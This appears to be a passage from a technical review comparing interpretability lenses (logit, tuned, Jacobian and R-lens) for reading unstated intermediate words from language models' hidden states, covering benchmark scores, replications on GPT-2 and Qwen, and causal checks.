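They chose that prompt to illustrate the problem, so their larger comparison is better evidence. It used six sets of prompts, and each prompt leaves unstated a word that the model should need. In the multilingual set, the model might have to complete a non-English sentence about the opposite of "big", and the unstated word is in English. The other sets were two-hop questions, arithmetic with several operations, passages that evoke a concept without naming it, misspelled words, and rhyming couplets with the second line missing.

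For each prompt, they chose one token position in advance and found the unstated word's best rank across all layers. They then plotted the share of words that reached the top $k$ against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve. A lens that always ranks the word first scores 1. If $k$ ran from 1 to 1,000, a word with a best rank of 10 would contribute 1 − ln 10/ln 1000, or 0.67, and one with a best rank of 100 would contribute 0.33.

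The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and evoked concepts. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on evoked concepts and couplets, where the chosen position was a full stop or a line break and the next token had little to do with the concept.

An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, repeated the comparison on the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, without a tuned lens:

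| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-hop questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Evoked concepts | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Couplets | 0.039 | 0.031 |

When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on next-token prediction instead, the order changed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and their Jacobian lens had a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the model. They regard the Jacobian lens's poor score on this test as a feature rather than a defect.

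One detail of their comparison supports their argument. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant it adds. Because that constant is the same for every text, the improvement in these layers owed little to a better reading of the hidden state.

Few other comparisons include a tuned lens. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) applied all three lenses to SenseNova-U1, a text-and-image model, and looked for the name of an object that a question implied. It reports that the logit and Jacobian lenses, but not the tuned lens, found the name at a later token in most questions. However, it fitted the tuned lens on only 200 passages, far fewer than Belrose and colleagues used.

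Some researchers still use tuned lenses to look for intermediate steps. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies one at every layer to find the unstated link in two-hop questions. It reads the lens at the last token of the question's subject, where the next token usually isn't the answer, and checks the link's rank, not just the top word. This should reduce the problem, because Gurnee and colleagues found that "Mars" appeared in the tuned lens's list at some layers, below the words for the output.

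### Why predicting the output hides intermediate steps

Neel Nanda (2026), who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write. He treats the tuned lens as a kind of linear regression. If the model is now representing basketball, the regression estimates what it will represent at the final layer, including associations that later layers have not yet computed. A Jacobian estimates the effect of representing basketball very slightly more, a change too small to trigger that later computation.

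*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* complicates this explanation with a theorem. If the final state is a smooth function $f$ of a hidden state $h$, and $h$ has a normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope of the best linear regression. The two methods would produce the same matrix under these conditions, so Nanda's explanation works only if real models violate the conditions.

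Regression and the average Jacobian probably give different results on hidden states, which aren't normally distributed if they contain features that are usually absent. Suppose a feature $x$ is 0 on nine texts in ten and 4 on the tenth, and a later MLP adds an associated word with strength $\max(0, x - 2)$. The word's strength rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 4, so the regression slope is 0.5. But the derivative is 0 on nine texts and 1 on the tenth, so the average Jacobian is only 0.1. The regression makes the association look five times as strong as the average Jacobian does, as Nanda's explanation predicts.

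The final state also depends on other tokens' hidden states, through attention. Suppose the final state is $u + c$, where $u$ comes from the hidden state being read and $c$ comes from other tokens. The hidden state being read also contains $w$, which the model doesn't use but which has a correlation of 0.8 with $c$. If all three have a variance of 1 and $u$ is independent of the others, the regression gives $w$ a weight of 0.8 and the Jacobian gives it none. The regression therefore predicts the final state better, with an error variance of 0.36 compared with 1 for the Jacobian, even though $w$ has no effect on the final state.

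Nanda also points to a simpler difference, which is that the Jacobian lens counts effects on later tokens. He reads the tests by Gurnee and colleagues as showing that a version limited to the current token is only slightly better than the logit lens, though they describe their results as fairly consistent across versions. If Nanda is right, a regression lens trained to predict later tokens might close much of the gap with the Jacobian lens. These comparisons don't appear to include one.

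### The R-lens and the failed replication on GPT-2

The R-lens, which changes the Jacobian lens's backward pass, gives clearer readings in early layers. Its developers used five of the same kinds of prompt and measured how often the unstated word reached the top ten, averaging over layers instead of taking the best layer. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest standard model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model they tested. It did better on all the others, and its lead grew with model size.

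The R-lens sometimes showed a word many layers earlier than the Jacobian lens did. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens at layer 14. On a question about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the Jacobian lens at layer 20. At the token "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.

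These results suggest that some of the early layers that the Jacobian lens can't read do contain information about words. They don't show that the model uses that information there. The R-lens ablations described earlier address that question, but they weren't limited to the few layers where the R-lens does better.

The Jacobian lens did much worse in an independent test on GPT-2. The researcher recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked the token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and the two lenses nearly tied at the remaining layer. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43.

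The first fit used only 30 text sequences, but increasing this to 150 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence helped much more. It improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but this was still much worse than the logit lens.

This test doesn't contradict the results on intermediate steps, because it didn't cover unstated words. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens was worst at predicting the next token. Using GPT-2 may also have favoured the logit lens, which works better on GPT-2 than on many other models.

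The researcher also measured how well each lens predicted the next five tokens of the text. This result is harder to dismiss because the test is closer to the Jacobian lens's purpose. The logit lens did better by 8 to 9 nats at every distance on the small model, and by 5 to 7 nats on the medium one. The missing constant discussed earlier might explain the Jacobian lens's poor probabilities, but the test gives no evidence that the lens responded correctly to changes.

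Other replications are more favourable to the Jacobian lens. The code repository *JLence* tested both lenses for next-token agreement on two sizes of Qwen2.5. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian lens's top word matched the model's top prediction in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens. Model size may explain part of the GPT-2 result. But the Jacobian lens also did better on all six sets of unstated words on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the choice of measure probably matters too.

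The GPT-2 researcher also found that keeping only the largest 1 percent of the numbers in the Jacobian lens's matrix put it ahead on next-token rank at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, this version produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens often come next, so a lens can do well on next-token rank by listing them without extracting anything specific to the text.

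### Effects at later tokens

A change to a hidden state can greatly affect a model's later output without affecting the next token. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it a prompt ending in "Q: Russia / A:" and replaced the hidden state for "Russia" with the one for "Japan" from a matching prompt. At any layer up to 21, this changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo". But the token after the country's name is a line break in both prompts. A test that compared outputs at the country's position would therefore find almost no change, and would count a lens whose readout switched from "Russia" to "Japan" as unfaithful.

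Gurnee and colleagues found a similar delay when they told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it. They added the lens vector for "lightning" to the hidden states of the user's message. The model didn't write the word until the point in its reply where it reported the thought.

A model may also represent something it never writes. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model was asked to think of a sport without naming it, and it described a boot hitting "a sphere". At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the sport's name a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation. A next-token score would count that 0.54 as a large error.

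The same problem arises when a model reasons in writing. Zahedi and colleagues found that the correct answer was often the top word in a hidden state before the model had written any reasoning. This happened for 89 to 92 percent of questions that required looking up a fact and 39 to 63 percent of those with several steps. Wrong answers used for comparison reached the top at most 5 percent of the time. Before the reasoning begins, the next token is the start of that reasoning, so a lens that shows the answer scores poorly even if the model is about to use it.

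### Attention and compensation by later layers

The opposite problem arises when attention brings in information in later layers, because a lens can then be right about the output for the wrong reason. In the Russia example, replacing the country's hidden state stopped working at layer 22, because later tokens had already picked up what they needed. Before then, the last token's hidden state probably didn't contain the answer, so a lens that showed "Moscow" there would have to guess it from other clues. The OCA lens is less prone to such guesses, but a test against the full model's output still counts the missing information as an error.

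Later layers can also partly undo a change. Suppose removing a feature that both the lens and the model read correctly lowers the lens's logit for "yes" by 2. If a later layer recovers the feature from elsewhere and adds back 1.5, the model's final logit falls by only 0.5. The lens will look four times too sensitive, even though it correctly described the hidden state at the layer where the feature was removed.

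Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that later layers can rebuild a concept in this way. They asked a model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another, using concept vectors they had split into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder.

| What they swapped | New item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
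| The items' own lens vectors | 88% |
| The part of the concept vectors made of lens vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |
| The remainder, with the lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked only because later layers used it to write the new item back into the lens directions. The effect was small here but larger in the two-hop version described earlier.

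These experiments inserted a concept instead of deleting one, so they don't measure how much of a deleted concept a model restores. To measure that, researchers could remove a direction at one layer, record how much of it returns at each later layer, and then repeat the removal while holding the direction at its new value. The difference between the two effects on the output would be the amount of compensation.

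### Where a behaviour is visible and where edits work

A lens can show a behaviour clearly in one part of a model while edits work better in another. Pettyjohn and colleagues used their OmniLens to look for toxic language at 192 points in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The points were of six types, including the inputs and outputs of the attention layers and MLPs. For each type, they subtracted a direction for toxic language at the points where toxic words were most visible. They kept only edits that raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) by no more than 10 percent.

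The MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, but editing them reduced toxic output the most, by 34 percent. This was about three times the reduction from an earlier method that edited only attention heads. The MLP inputs showed a lot of toxicity, but editing them made the output more toxic. Across the six types, the rank correlation between visible toxicity and the effect of editing was −0.43.

With only six types, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, since its standard error is about 0.45 when there is no real relationship. The individual results are more informative, although they come from single runs and the best places to edit differed between GPT-2 and the LLaMA model. Editing the attention inputs worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in the LLaMA model.

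*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes one way such a mismatch can arise. An attention head may write something that points towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. Both a direct readout and a tuned lens then give the head a low score, as they would a head that did nothing. A researcher has to change the head's output and run the rest of the model to tell the two cases apart.

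Visibility can still be a useful guide to where to edit. In another experiment, Pettyjohn and colleagues added missing facts to a model's hidden states to help it answer multi-step questions, and used a lens to choose the layer. With strong edits, using the chosen layer produced 61 percent of the best possible gain on the 8-billion-parameter model and 82 percent on the 70-billion-parameter one. Always using the last layer produced 34 percent and 66 percent, respectively.

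### Why readouts still need a causal check

Researchers who favour causal tests can reply that a sensible list of words doesn't show that the model uses them. This objection applies to the comparison on unstated words, because Gurnee and colleagues decided in advance which word the model should need. A lens gets credit for showing "Mars" whether or not the model uses that word at that position.

Zahedi and colleagues named a city and asked a model which capital belongs to that city's state or country. The lens could read this unstated link both at the city's token and at the position where the model answers. Swapping it at the city's token changed the answer on 92 to 98 percent of questions, but the model didn't use it at the answer position. A test that checked only whether the state or country was readable would have credited the lens at both positions.

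Nanda considers the Jacobian lens useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and expects it to produce some false positives. In a reply to his review, a commenter describes testing whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a baseline that analysed only the words in the text. This lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

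Gurnee and colleagues ran causal checks on the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses. On two-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unstated word changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Swaps along Jacobian directions also changed the answer more often than swaps along the others, in all three sizes of Claude model they tested.

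These checks also use the model's next-token output, but they measure it at the end of a question that requires the concept, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The next-token output can be a good comparison for a Jacobian lens at a position where the prompt calls for the concept. It is a poor one at an arbitrary position in ordinary text, because the model may not use the concept until much later.

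### What a score over later tokens would require

A more general test would change a hidden state at one position and compare how the lens's output changes with how the model's predictions change at many later positions. The researcher would first have to choose the text that follows the changed position. Keeping the original text makes the runs with and without the change easy to compare, but that text may reveal the answer and hide the effect of the change. If the model generates the text instead, the runs can diverge after a single different word, so the researcher needs many samples.

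The output-change budget would also have to cover the whole continuation. For the original model $P$ and the altered model $Q$, the total divergence over $T$ tokens is

$$D_{KL}\big(P(y_{1:T})\,\|\,Q(y_{1:T})\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<i}\sim P}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(y_i\,|\,y_{<i})\,\|\,Q(y_i\,|\,y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<i}$ means the tokens before $y_i$. A budget of 0.2 nats over 50 tokens is only 0.004 nats per token on average, not far above the rounding error of about 0.001 nats mentioned earlier. The test would need either a larger budget or more precise arithmetic.

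A Jacobian lens gives one list of words for all later positions, so the researcher also needs a rule for combining the model's responses at those positions. An unweighted average can hide a brief but important effect. If a change raises the logit of "Tokyo" by 5 at one position and has no effect at 49 others, the average increase is 0.1. Taking the largest response would preserve the effect but also pick up more noise. Giving more weight to the few high-energy position pairs mentioned earlier might be a compromise, but the researcher would have to choose the weights without looking at the lenses' scores.

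Some dispositions won't show up in any ordinary continuation. To detect them, the researcher could add a question that calls for the concept, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they asked the model to report an implanted thought. The researcher would also have to ask the same questions without altering the hidden states, because the question alone might suggest the answer.

A score over later tokens would favour the Jacobian lens, just as a next-token score favours the tuned lens. A fairer test would build each kind of lens for both targets. Gurnee and colleagues have already made Jacobian lenses that count only the current token or only later ones, and researchers could train tuned lenses on the same two targets. Testing all four lenses on both scores would show how much of the difference comes from which tokens a lens targets and how much from using derivatives instead of training.
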